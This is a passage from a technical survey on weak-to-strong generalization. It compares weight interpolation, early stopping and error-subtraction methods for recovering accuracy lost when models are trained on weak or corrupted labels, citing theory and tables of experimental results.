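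Li and Zhang also prove a bound on test loss that grows with the distance each layer has moved. The bound applies to new questions labelled in the same way as the training questions. With weak labels, a small bound would therefore mean that the student predicts the supervisor's labels well on new questions, including the wrong labels. So although a mixture at α has moved only α times as far as the fine-tuned model, the bound doesn't show that the mixture is more accurate.

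### One mixing weight or an earlier stop

Mixing at α = 0.8 takes back a fifth of everything the student learned. Stopping early does something more selective. In a linear model trained by very small gradient steps, the student covers a share

1 − e^(−ψt)

of the distance to the supervisor by time t, in each independent direction of the data, where ψ is the variance of the data in that direction. The student learns prominent features quickly and faint ones slowly, so an early stop mainly holds back the faint ones.

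Which method removes more supervisor error depends on where the error is. Suppose the data has a fast group of directions and a slow group with a tenth of the variance. In one group, the base model's squared error is 3.9 and the supervisor's is 0.1, so the student has the most to learn there. In the other, the base model's is 0.1 and the supervisor's is 0.9, so the student mostly picks up errors. The base model's errors are unrelated to the supervisor's in both groups. The table shows the student's squared error with each method at its best setting.

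| Where the supervisor's errors mostly are | Fully trained student | Best mixture | Best early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow directions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Fast directions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the supervisor's errors are in the slow directions, it is best to stop training when the student has covered 93% of the distance in the fast directions and 24% in the slow ones, because it has then learned most of the task and few of the errors. If the errors are in the fast directions, the student has copied them completely by the time it has learned the task, and stopping early gains almost nothing. The mixture does equally well in both cases because it covers the same fraction of the distance in every direction.

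*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a case where the errors are in slow directions. The networks have a random, fixed first layer, and training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor is narrow and has the best output weights possible for its width, so it errs only because it is too small. The student is infinitely wide, starts from zero and learns from the supervisor's predictions.

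As training goes on, the student's error from what it has yet to learn falls, while its error from copying the supervisor's particular set of random features rises. With a well-chosen stopping time and a target of a single degree of complexity, the student's error is on the order of the square of the supervisor's. On a scale where predicting zero gives an error of 1, a supervisor with an error of 0.01 can produce a student with an error of roughly 0.0001. No stopping time can do better than the square, a limit that Medvedev and colleagues had proved in 2025 for a closely related model. If training never stops, the student's error ends up equal to the supervisor's.

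These results treat the random features as Gaussian, an approximation that the paper's simulations support. When part of the target is too complex for the supervisor to represent, no stopping time recovers that part, and the student improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor. When the target has two parts that the student learns at different speeds, the best stopping time for one can be too late for the other.

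Interpolation would not improve accuracy in this setting. The student starts from zero, so a mixture of its starting point and its fully trained version is the supervisor's prediction multiplied by α. The supervisor's output weights were already the best available, including their overall scale, so shrinking them can only raise the error. This case corresponds to the row of the first table where the overlap equals the student's own error.

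The same contrast appears with 0/1 accuracy, the fraction of answers that are right. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small nonlinear image network, the student, that learns from a linear one, the supervisor. Each artificial image contains easy signals, hard signals or one of each, plus noise. The supervisor is reliable when an easy signal is present and is no better than chance when there are only hard ones. The student can learn the hard signals from images that contain both kinds, because the supervisor labels those correctly.

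Oh, Song and Yun prove that, with enough data, the student at some early point in training predicts the true label of every training image, even those the supervisor mislabelled, and almost never errs on new ones. In a simulation with 20,000 training images, test accuracy came close to 100% and then declined with further training, though they have no proof of the decline. They also found that with 2,000 images, the student beat its supervisor even after fitting all the weak labels, so early stopping isn't always needed.

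Interpolating back toward the student's starting weights would not undo the decline. Those weights are random and tiny, so mixing them in mostly shrinks the trained weights. In this architecture, as with a classification head that starts at zero, shrinking the weights scales the scores without changing the answers. Neither theorem supports interpolation, because both concern students whose starting weights contain no information about the task.

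Real supervisors may also make the other kind of error, in a prominent direction that the student learns early. This can happen when a supervisor relies on an obvious cue, such as a keyword. If the linear model applies, mixing should then work better than stopping early, provided the base model doesn't rely on the same cue. No study appears to have compared the two methods on supervisors chosen for the kind of error they make.

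### What a pretrained start does and doesn't guarantee

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does analyse a student that starts with some knowledge. The true answer depends on a single direction in the data through a nonlinear function, and pretraining supplies a first estimate of that direction. If the estimate is close enough, the pull toward the truth is stronger than the supervisor's bias, and the student stays in a favourable region. The proof guarantees only a small region, between 0.6° and 6.1° around the truth for the functions tested, but in simulations it extended to about 50°. From a random start, the same model fails to learn even from correct labels.

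The paper's bound on the student's squared distance from the truth has the form

q × (limit at the start) + (1 − q) × (floor)

where q shrinks as training continues. Part of the floor comes from the supervisor and grows with the square of its bias, so longer training cannot remove it. The formula resembles a mixture of two models, but both terms are upper limits on error, and the overlap does not appear. Suppose the base model and the student are each 5° from the truth. If they are on opposite sides, the halfway mixture is exactly right (after rescaling to the same length). If they are on the same side, mixing gains nothing. The theorem allows both.

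The same paper also reports tests on hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two language models. Students built on roughly the first 15 of 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B failed to beat their supervisor, while those built on later checkpoints succeeded. These students trained only a linear output layer on a frozen network, so mixing weights would be identical to mixing logits. The pretrained features never changed, so a mixture would have no feature damage to repair. Full fine-tuning can damage features, so these results are weaker evidence about it.

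A good starting point can also contain errors. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a regression where only a few of many features matter and pretraining has already picked out some features, rightly or wrongly. In a diagonal linear network, each feature's coefficient is the product of two trainable weights. The paper calculates which solutions training favors when many fit the data. To leading order, training penalizes a new feature in proportion to the size of its coefficient but doesn't penalize an inherited feature whose coefficient keeps its original sign, whether or not that feature matters.

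Declèves and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy, stopping training at a suitable early point gives a model that has learned all the features that matter and no new false ones. False features it inherited can survive. Training reliably removes them only when the labels have no noise and there is enough data.

Interpolation has the same limitation in a simpler form. If the base model gives a useful feature and a useless one the same coefficient, and fine-tuning removes both, a mixture restores both coefficients to 1 − α of their original size. Whether that helps depends on how much of what the base model inherited was right, which will differ by task. Declèves and colleagues also assume that features are independent and that labels are correct except for random noise. A supervisor's systematic errors could make a false feature look useful in the labels, and then even the guarantee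 against new false features would no longer apply.

### Why two biased sources need not add up to the truth

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) give the most direct theoretical argument against combining a base model with weak labels in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They treat a language model as a blend of several behaviours, such as different personas. The base model has the right behaviours in the wrong proportions, while the weak supervisor has the right proportions but a flawed version of each behaviour. The aim is to get the base model's behaviours in the supervisor's proportions.

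The paper models weak-label training as fitting the weak labels and the base model's own data together, with a factor λ that sets how much the base data counts. In ordinary linear regression on the same inputs, this joint fit is exactly the mixture at α = 1/(1 + λ), so the argument carries over to interpolation in the linear case, though the paper does not discuss mixing weights. It concludes that the combined estimate is generally not consistent, meaning it does not converge to the truth even with unlimited data. Both sources are biased, and averaging them usually does not cancel the biases.

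The linear formula leads to the same conclusion. With squared errors of 4 and 1, the best mixture is perfect only if the overlap is −2, when the two errors point in exactly opposite directions. But an inconsistent estimate can still be an improvement. At zero overlap, the best mixture cuts the better model's squared error by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8, though more weak labels never bring it to zero. The result rules out full recovery in general, but not partial recovery.

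An idealised alternative in the same paper is consistent. It identifies the separate behaviours in the base model and uses the weak labels only to choose which ones to use. A small test of teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona approximated this by grouping the base model's replies and fine-tuning on the group closest to the weak data. The model picked up the persona without losing accuracy, whereas direct training on the weak data made it less accurate. Mixing the two models with a single α can't take the behaviours from the base model and only the choice among them from the weak labels.

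### From squared error to right answers

Most of these results concern squared error, and accuracy can behave differently. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer to ordinary classification by using KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. They show that the student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models. A student that copies its supervisor almost perfectly therefore cannot be much better than it, so they warn against training too hard on weak labels.

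Moving back toward the base model normally increases disagreement with the supervisor. The bound then allows a larger improvement, but also a decline of the same size. Yao and colleagues prove a version of the misfit theorem, with a guaranteed gain, for a KL-type loss. But it applies to regression and needs an extra assumption about the models' confidence, so it guarantees nothing about a classifier's accuracy.

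Mixing two models can lower both squared error and accuracy. Suppose the correct score on every question is +1, and any positive score counts as a right answer. On half the questions the base model scores +1 and the student scores −3, and on the other half the scores are swapped. Each model has a mean squared error of 8 and an accuracy of 50%. The halfway mixture scores −1 on every question, so its mean squared error falls to 4 and its accuracy falls to zero.

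What matters for accuracy is the margin, the distance of the score from the decision threshold. If the base model is right by a margin m0 and the student is wrong by m1, a mixture of their logits is right when

α < m0 / (m0 + m1)

With m0 = 1 and m1 = 0.5, any α below 0.67 recovers the correct answer. If the student is wrong by 3, α has to be below 0.25, and a mixture that close to the base model will probably have lost many of the answers the student had learned. Recovery is therefore most likely when the student's margins are small on the supervisor's errors and large on the rest of the task. Long training on systematic errors tends to increase the student's margins on them, because the loss falls as the student becomes more confident. Long training can therefore make recovery harder, even though the earlier result was that long-trained students have the most to gain.

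This also limits what averaging logits can achieve. On a two-choice question with a fixed threshold, the mixture can be right only if at least one of the two models is. With more choices, it can sometimes be right when both models are wrong. If the base model's scores for three options are 3, 2 and 0 and the student's are 0, 2 and 3, the halfway mixture picks the middle option, which neither model chose. Mixing the weights of a deep network need not follow either rule. If a weight mixture on a two-choice task correctly answers many questions that both models got wrong, with the same threshold throughout, the linear account can't explain the gain.

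## Experiments with correct labels: what the path looks like without supervisor error

The most complete measurements of the path come from image classifiers fine-tuned on correct labels. These models had no supervisor errors to undo, so any gain from mixing them with the base model has another cause. They therefore serve as a baseline for judging whether a performance peak partway along the path of a weak-label model reflects the removal of supervisor errors.

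CLIP can sort images into categories it was never specifically trained on, and its accuracy holds up unusually well on unfamiliar kinds of image. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet photographs but less accurate on most other pictures of the same objects. Wortsman and colleagues developed WiSE-FT to keep the improvement and recover the lost accuracy.

### The WiSE-FT curves

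Their main experiment fine-tuned every layer of a large CLIP model on ImageNet and tested the mixtures on ImageNet and five related sets. ImageNetV2 is a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older network misclassified. The table gives accuracy in percent.

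| Test set | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 72.1 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 65.4 |
| Average of the last five | 73.3 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 68.6 |

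On all six sets, the whole curve lies on or above the straight line between the endpoints, and some mixture beats both endpoints. The margin over the line can be large, as on ImageNet-A, where the halfway mixture scores 79.9% and the line is at 71.5%.

Averaged over the five unfamiliar sets, the mixture at α = 0.5 beats the fine-tuned model by 8.3 points, and the best single α beats it by 8.8. But the base model also beats the fine-tuned model on these images, by 4.7 points, so using the base model alone would give more than half of the gain. Compared with the base model, mixing adds 3.6 points at α = 0.5 and 4.1 at the best α.

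The ImageNet row is the closest match to a weak-label experiment, because the test questions in such experiments usually come from the same source as the training questions. The peak there is 87.1%, 0.9 points above the fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues repeated this kind of test on six smaller datasets, and α = 0.5 gained 0.7 to 2.8 points. A peak a point or two above the fine-tuned model is therefore normal even when the labels are right.

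For the two CLIP models examined most closely, fixing α at 0.5 lowered the average of ImageNet and the unfamiliar sets by at most 0.4 points, but lowered results on individual test sets by up to 2.4 points.

Mixing helped even when the base model was bad at the task. CLIP scored below 30% on unfamiliar satellite images and wildlife photographs before fine-tuning, but the halfway mixture beat the fine-tuned model by 3.5 points on the satellite images and 6.2 on the wildlife photographs. This is mildly encouraging for language tasks where the base model starts out weak.

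The benefit of mixing also depends on which layers are trained. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the final layer, the best mixture barely beat the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, 85.3% to 85.2%. On the unfamiliar sets, the best mixture still beat the better endpoint by 2.5 points. If a student trains only an output layer on weak labels, mixing will probably help little on ordinary test questions, unless the student has learned supervisor errors that mixing can remove.

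### Why the path rarely collapses

Swapping two of a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged. Two networks trained separately can therefore learn similar features but store them in different units, and averaging their weights then blends unrelated features. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's units and usually changes them only a little, so each weight still has roughly the same function in both models.

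Wortsman and colleagues link their curves to an earlier finding by Neyshabur and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice and found low error along the whole straight line between the two resulting models. This finding makes a usable path plausible but doesn't prove that one exists for every fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues call the exact shape of the error surface an open problem.

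Language models behave similarly. In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. Interpolating from the negative copy's weights to the positive copy's made the generated text steadily more positive, while its perplexity (how improbable a second language model finds the text) stayed level.

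The same paper also reports a clear failure of interpolation. Rofin and colleagues took DistilGPT-2, a smaller model, and pretrained a second network with the same architecture from scratch on different text. None of the mixtures they tested produced acceptable language. The two networks did not start from a shared pretrained model, and their weights were much further apart than those of a base model and its fine-tuned version.

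The GPT-2 Large experiment also offers some support for treating a fine-tuned network as nearly linear. Combining the models' weights and combining their logits gave almost identical curves for sentiment and perplexity over the ordinary range of mixing coefficients. However, the fine-tuning was gentle, with 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, discuss earlier experiments in which the loss did not fall steadily along the path from a network's random starting weights to its trained weights. In many of those cases the weights had moved a long way. Brown and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mostly avoids this problem because people limit how far the weights move. A student trained for many passes over weak labels may exceed that limit, so its path needs to be measured.

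### Correct answers that neither model gave

The obvious explanation for a peak is that each model corrects some of the other's mistakes. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) checked this by sorting test images into eight groups by whether the base CLIP model, the fine-tuned model and their average each classified the image correctly.

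On 10.6% of images, the average and the base model were right but the fine-tuned model was wrong. More surprisingly, the average was also right on many images that both models got wrong, especially unfamiliar ones. Images that both models got right and the average got wrong were much rarer, at only about 0.5% of every test set.

On ImageNet-R, the number of these new correct answers, minus the number of images that both models got right and the average got wrong, was larger than the average's total improvement over the better endpoint. On the images that exactly one model got right, the average did worse than the better model. Total accuracy can therefore peak between the endpoints even when averaging lowers accuracy on the images where the models disagree.

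Lin and colleagues explain the new answers using the example of a picture of a brown dog on grass. Both models partly recognise the dog's shape, but one has learned to associate grass with cows and the other brown fur with camels.

| Score for | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misled by the grass | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model misled by the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

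The average of the two models gives the right answer, dog, even though each model alone gives a wrong one. The evidence for dog is the same in both models, but the misleading cues point to different wrong answers, so averaging weakens them.

Lin and colleagues ran a simulation with three classes and two models. Each model used two reliable cues and three unreliable ones, and each unreliable cue had a 90% chance of being reset at random in the test. Either model alone was right 86.6% of the time, and averaging the two raised accuracy to 97.4%.

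They also built a test in which handwritten digits came with 32 coloured patches, each a misleading cue. At one level of scrambling, two separately trained networks scored 71% and 72%, and averaging their outputs gave 79%. When all the patches shared a single colour, there was only one misleading cue to learn, and averaging didn't help because both networks had learned it. They scored 37.4% and 37.6%, and averaging their outputs gave 37.4%.

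This account applies only partly to weak labels because averaging logits cannot correct the answer to a yes-or-no question that both models get wrong. Chess offers more opportunities for the effect because it has many possible moves. The single-colour result also suggests that mixing will help little if the supervisor's errors come from a cue the base model already favours.

The fully fine-tuned CLIP model was right on only 37% of ImageNet-A but gave its answers an average probability above 70%. Lin and colleagues argue that this overconfidence lets the fine-tuned model override correct answers from the base model. When they fine-tuned on blended pairs of images with softened labels before averaging, mean accuracy on the five unfamiliar sets rose from 63.0% to 64.9%.

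To check whether confidence was responsible, they kept the ordinary fine-tuned model and reduced its share of the mixture, which gave 64.1%. But this amounts to standard interpolation with α chosen separately for each test set using the test answers, which could explain part of the gain.

Wortsman and colleagues found the opposite pattern when only the final layer was trained, and the base model was usually more confident on unfamiliar images. They measured confidence by the gap between the top two raw scores, so the results are not directly comparable.

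### Where mixing only trades one skill for another

Brown and colleagues found no such peak when they studied model editing, which makes a narrow change to what a trained model does. They edited an image classifier to recognise vehicles on snow, and adapted CLIP to recognise handwritten digits and house numbers and to estimate distances from a car. Moving from the original model to the edited one generally raised accuracy on the new task and lowered it on ImageNet.

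The trade-off was still favourable. The curves of one accuracy against the other bulged outwards, so an intermediate model kept more of both skills than random switching between the two models would. The pattern also appeared when the edit changed only one layer. On corrupted ImageNet images, accuracy generally fell all the way from the original model to the edited one.

The editing results probably differ from WiSE-FT's because of what the two endpoint models could do. CLIP and its ImageNet fine-tuned version both made useful predictions on the same tasks, and their errors differed enough for a mixture to beat both. The editing experiments measured two separate tasks, and each had a clearly better endpoint. A weak-label experiment has only one task, but if the base model is close to guessing on it, the curve may look more like the editing results.

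Brown and colleagues observe that if training changes only the final layer and the loss is convex (as the usual classification loss is), the fit to the fine-tuning task improves steadily along the path. When the labels come from a weak supervisor, the model therefore fits the supervisor's labels steadily better, whether or not its true accuracy improves.

Language models trained on preferences give another example of a trade. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, mixed a model fine-tuned on example replies with a later version trained to produce replies that people prefer. A separate model scored the results, and the mixtures usually scored between the two endpoints. (The "weak" models in the title are these two endpoints. No weak supervisor is involved.)

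That led them to try the opposite direction with ExPO, a method that continues past the preference-trained model to an α between 1.1 and 1.5. They applied it to 12 public models and used GPT-4 to judge the replies against its own, correcting for its bias toward long answers. Every model improved by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points.

The gains were larger for some models that had seen less training data. The win rate of a model trained on 20% of the preference data rose from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of an ordinary model trained on all the data. Zheng and colleagues suggest that preference training often moves the model too little, partly because it penalises moving far from the starting model. This fits the linear theory, in which the best α is above 1 for a student that stopped too soon.

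Extrapolating past the student would be risky with weak labels, because it would exaggerate the supervisor's errors along with the skill. Zheng and colleagues saw a version of this problem with ExPO, which can also amplify accidental habits from training, such as writing longer replies. Their controlled tests used GPT-4's preferences, so "correct labels" describes them only loosely.

### The evidence from 2026

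Recent studies outside ImageNet have also found that interpolation sometimes restores lost abilities with little loss on the new task and sometimes only trades one for the other. *Losing the name before the box* measured coverage, the share of objects outside a detector's new vocabulary that the detector still put a box around. Fine-tuning reduced one detector's coverage from 98% to 78%. Moving detectors' weights a quarter of the way back to the base model (α = 0.75) raised coverage in every setting tried, across three architectures and two new domains, and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.47 points.

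Fine-tuning reduced coverage only for categories the base model had learned in pretraining, and it raised coverage of categories the model had never learned. Moving back toward the base model can therefore restore old abilities, but there is no reason to expect it to add ones the base model never had.

Ordinary tests can also miss the damage. Two ways of training a detector gave the same accuracy on the new task but differed by 11 points in coverage. Similarly, when Wortsman and colleagues changed the learning rate tenfold, ImageNet accuracy changed by 0.3 points, but accuracy on unfamiliar images changed by as much as 8 points.

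Interpolation worked better for an image-and-text model fine-tuned on 200 bird species than for the detectors. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, the halfway mixture raised the score on held-out categories from 71.6 to 82.3 and the score on the trained species from 91.1 to 91.5.

*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) found no peak in speech recognition. It tested five mixtures with α from 0.3 to 0.7, and on its main test the error rate rose steadily as the mixture moved towards the base model. On a second test, mixing gave an error rate of 8.71%, between the endpoints' 7.95% and 9.18%. The fine-tuned model did best on the main test, even though its labels and training were of the same ordinary kind that had produced peaks for CLIP.

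Interpolating after training can also replace a term that restrains the model during training, but it can't replace a better training signal. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) trained a model to find videos by when things happen in them, using one term to teach this skill and another to protect its general search ability. Training without the protective term and interpolating afterwards gave the same result as training with it. But interpolating an ordinary fine-tuned model mostly gave worse results at the same level of general ability, because that model was trained without the term that taught the new skill. Weak labels pose a similar problem, since interpolation adds no information about which labels were wrong.

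Scaling the whole weight change by a single α may also be too crude. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes MonoSoup, which takes one fine-tuned model and rescales different parts of its weight change by different amounts, without using any data. On a small CLIP model, this improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Interpolating from the MonoSoup model also gave a consistently better curve than interpolating from the original fine-tuned model. Some parts of a weight change evidently do more harm than others, even when the labels are correct.

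### Separating regained breadth from corrected errors

When CLIP mixtures beat both endpoints on sketches or unusual photographs, they have regained breadth that narrow training had reduced. Mixing a base model with a student trained on weak labels could improve performance in the same way, even if the mixture still repeated every error the student learned from its supervisor. The mixture's peak performance therefore combines the effects of regaining breadth and removing supervisor errors.

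Burns and colleagues' setup includes a strong ceiling model, fine-tuned on correct labels, that can help estimate how much of the gain from mixing comes from removing supervisor errors. Interpolating between this model and the base model shows how much mixing helps when there are no supervisor errors to remove. If accuracy on this path peaks 1 point above the better endpoint and accuracy on the student's path peaks 5 points above its better endpoint, removing supervisor errors could account for about 4 points of the student's gain. This estimate is only approximate because the student starts with lower accuracy and has more room to improve, but two equally small peaks would be a reason to doubt that mixing had corrected many supervisor errors.

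## Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels: can error be separated from skill in the weights?

Comparing a student with a model trained on correct labels gives only a rough idea of how many errors mixing removes. Researchers can count these errors more directly by deliberately corrupting some correct labels. They then know which labels are wrong, and they can train a second model without those examples to see how much the errors reduce accuracy. But these errors are artificial, and students respond very differently to different kinds of error.

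### Three kinds of wrong label

A random flip replaces a label with another class regardless of what the picture shows. No rule predicts these errors, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual examples. Class-to-class errors follow a fixed pattern, such as labelling some cats as dogs, which the network can partly learn as a rule. Other errors depend on a visible feature, so that every picture with a white patch in one corner might get the same label. These are the easiest to learn, and the network will repeat them on any new picture with the patch. A supervisor that relies on a keyword makes somewhat similar errors, though the keyword rarely determines its labels as consistently as the patch does.

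Burns and colleagues compared six sets of weak labels with the same error rate on their language tasks. One set came from an ordinary weak model. For the others they started from the true labels and flipped:

- a random selection
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the questions it answered correctly with most confidence.

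PGR varied widely between the label sets. Students learned to reproduce errors much faster when the errors were on the longest questions than when they came from a weak model. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues combined the supervisor's own errors with random ones. They trained only linear output layers on frozen features, giving the supervisor the first 300 features and the student all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. They then randomly flipped some of the supervisor's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so it had averaged out the random errors and copied the supervisor's own.

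They also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the training term that rewards confident answers, PGR was only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. None of these tests mixed weights, but they suggest that a result for random flips may be weak evidence about a supervisor whose errors the student can predict.

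### The path under random flips

Random flips can still do great damage if the network trains long enough to memorise them. *LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) fine-tuned the last layers of a pretrained image classifier on ten sets of medical images. On one set, with half the training labels flipped, test accuracy was 94.9% after the best pass through the data and 50.6% after the last. The same network reached 96.6% without flips. The paper used the test answers to find the best pass, so 94.9% is an upper limit for early stopping, but stopping early could evidently avoid most of the damage.

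In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with some labels randomly flipped, until it fitted nearly every training label, right or wrong. They then tested mixtures of this model and the base model. As the fine-tuned model's share increased, accuracy first rose on the correctly labelled training images, while the mixtures still did not fit the wrong labels. As the share increased further, the mixtures began to fit the wrong labels too, and test accuracy fell.

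This interior peak occurs with known label errors, and it is the closest result so far to the hopeful case. With 40% of labels flipped, the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model scored 76.2%, against 98.5% for one trained without the wrong labels, which left a lot of accuracy to regain. Averaging weights after fine-tuning on correct labels usually adds only a point or two. The output layer can't explain the peak, because Mozafari and colleagues built it from the class names and kept it frozen.

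The path went through the same stages as training, so Mozafari and colleagues describe it as early stopping after training has finished. Its advantage is that it requires no retraining or intermediate checkpoints. But someone still has to choose α, and they suggest using validation accuracy to do so. The peak accuracy along the path also has to exceed the base model's.

### Subtracting the errors

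Mozafari and colleagues' main proposal is a different edit, called CUTS (corrective unlearning in task space). They treat the change made by fine-tuning as the sum of two parts:

θ1 − θ0 = skill part + error part

If the error part can be estimated, it can be subtracted and the skill part left alone. The method works as follows:

1. Take a small set of images that were not used in training, and give all of them wrong labels of the suspected kind. This is the proxy set. In most experiments it was 2% of the original training data.
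2. Fine-tune the student further on the proxy set. This strengthens the effect of the errors. With random flips, the model ends up close to guessing.
3. Subtract the student's weights from the new model's weights. The difference, τ, is the estimated error direction.
4. Use θ1 − kτ as the corrected model, where k sets the size of the correction.

To choose k without correct labels, Mozafari and colleagues try values from 0.05 to 4 and examine the network's representations of the proxy images just before its output layer. Random and class-to-class label errors blur the clusters that images of the same class normally form. They therefore pick the k at which an image and its nearest neighbours most often get the same predicted class, with a penalty if the model stops predicting some classes. One could in principle use the same score to choose α, but like agreement between rewordings, it could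 be high for a student that is consistently wrong.

The table gives the results for CLIP on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last column is the share of the lost accuracy that the correction regained. It resembles PGR but starts from the student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's.

| Wrong training labels | Before | After | Trained without them | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 93.5 | about 97 | 98.7 | about 68 |
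| 40% random | 76.2 | 95.5 | 98.5 | 87 |
| 60% random | 51.9 | 91.8 | 98.4 | 86 |
| 80% random | 22.7 | 80.9 | 98.0 | 77 |
| 20% class-to-class | 94.7 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 68 |
| 40% class-to-class | 83.1 | 95.5 | 98.4 | 81 |

With only 10% random flips, the student started at 96.9% and gained less than a point. On CIFAR-100, the correction raised accuracy from 72.5% to 83.1% with 40% random flips and from 60.5% to 82.2% with 40% class-to-class errors. On MNIST with 60% random flips, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 96.8%. Across all the CLIP tests with wrong labels, the average share regained was 69.4%.

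Subtracting a random change of the same size did almost nothing, so the direction matters. But subtraction does not always beat fine-tuning on a small set of correct labels. Mozafari and colleagues also fine-tuned the student on the proxy images with their true labels. This did slightly better than subtraction on CIFAR-10 with 60% random flips (94.2%) and much better on CIFAR-100 with 80% (74.3% against 64.9%), though subtraction did better on average.

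To test errors tied to a visible feature, they whitened a small patch in the corner of some training images and gave those images one fixed label. The resulting models classified ordinary images normally but gave that label to any image with the patch. With DINOv3, a strong pretrained image model, subtraction reduced the share of patched images that got the planted label from 100% to 2% or less. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 4.3 points in five of six tests, and from 89.0% to 72.8% in the sixth.

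Fine-tuning the same models on correctly labelled images did almost nothing to remove the planted label. None of those images had the patch, so none contradicted the false rule. Ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. A supervisor's rule of thumb could persist in the same way if the trusted questions never include a case where it fails.

### Why pretraining matters for the correction

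The method worked far better on strongly pretrained networks. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly flipped, it regained 87% of the lost accuracy for CLIP and 81% for DINOv3. It regained 42% for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and 21% for a smaller network trained from random weights. These networks also differ in size and design, but Mozafari and colleagues saw the same trend when they compared randomly initialized and pretrained versions of one network family.

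The networks trained from random weights were also fragile. A random change that barely affected CLIP cut one such network's accuracy from 60.0% to 9.9%. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that strong pretraining keeps different abilities in more separate directions of the weights, so an edit can change one without damaging the others. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) offers some indirect support. Pretraining a network on images without labels, before training it on the same images with noisy labels, improved both its accuracy and its ability to detect wrong labels.

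### How subtraction differs from moving toward the base model

Unlike subtraction, mixing uses the base model's weights, and it shrinks the skill and error parts of the weight change by the same proportion. Accuracy can still peak partway between the two models, because it doesn't change in proportion to the weights. In the CLIP experiment, a fraction of the weight change was enough to predict most of the correct labels, while fitting the memorised errors took more. If the student learns an error as early and as firmly as the task, mixing doesn't have this advantage.

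Mozafari and colleagues also found that the direction CUTS subtracts is nearly at right angles to the total change made by fine-tuning. Moving back toward the base model therefore hardly moves the weights in that direction, and the corrected models lie off the interpolation path. Even if a student only loses skill along with error on that path, some other edit could still repair it.

The right angle also raises doubts about the two-part picture. If the error part were a large share of the total change, the two directions would normally overlap noticeably. Either the error part is small, or the method repairs the student without reversing what the wrong labels did. Some evidence supports the second explanation. With class-to-class errors, the correction pointed partly the same way as fine-tuning on correct labels, with a cosine of up to 0.45 (1 would mean the same direction). With random flips,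 the cosine was only about 0.1. So the experiments show that an edit can remove errors while keeping most of the skill, but they don't establish that the network stores the two separately.

As the correction gets stronger, the model misclassifies some correctly labelled training images, often starting with ambiguous or unusual ones. A weak-label student could similarly lose rare correct answers.

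### Limiting how far training can move

Another approach keeps the student close to the base model throughout training. Li and Zhang tested a simple version in which each layer can move at most a distance D from its pretrained weights. If a training step takes a layer further, the method pulls it straight back to that distance. Each pull interpolates between the layer's current and pretrained weights, with α equal to D divided by the distance the layer had reached.

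Training then continues, so the student can still adjust its weights within the distance limit to fit the patterns that reduce the training loss most. Mixing after training doesn't allow this adjustment. The table shows test accuracy (%) for a small pretrained network learning to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. The ordinary version already used early stopping.

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary fine-tuning | With distance limit | Gain |
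|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 65.0 | 69.5 | 4.4 |
| 40% random | 57.5 | 62.7 | 5.3 |
| 60% random | 44.6 | 51.2 | 6.6 |
| 80% random | 27.1 | 30.2 | 3.1 |
| 25% from another network's mistakes | 67.5 | 68.9 | 1.4 |

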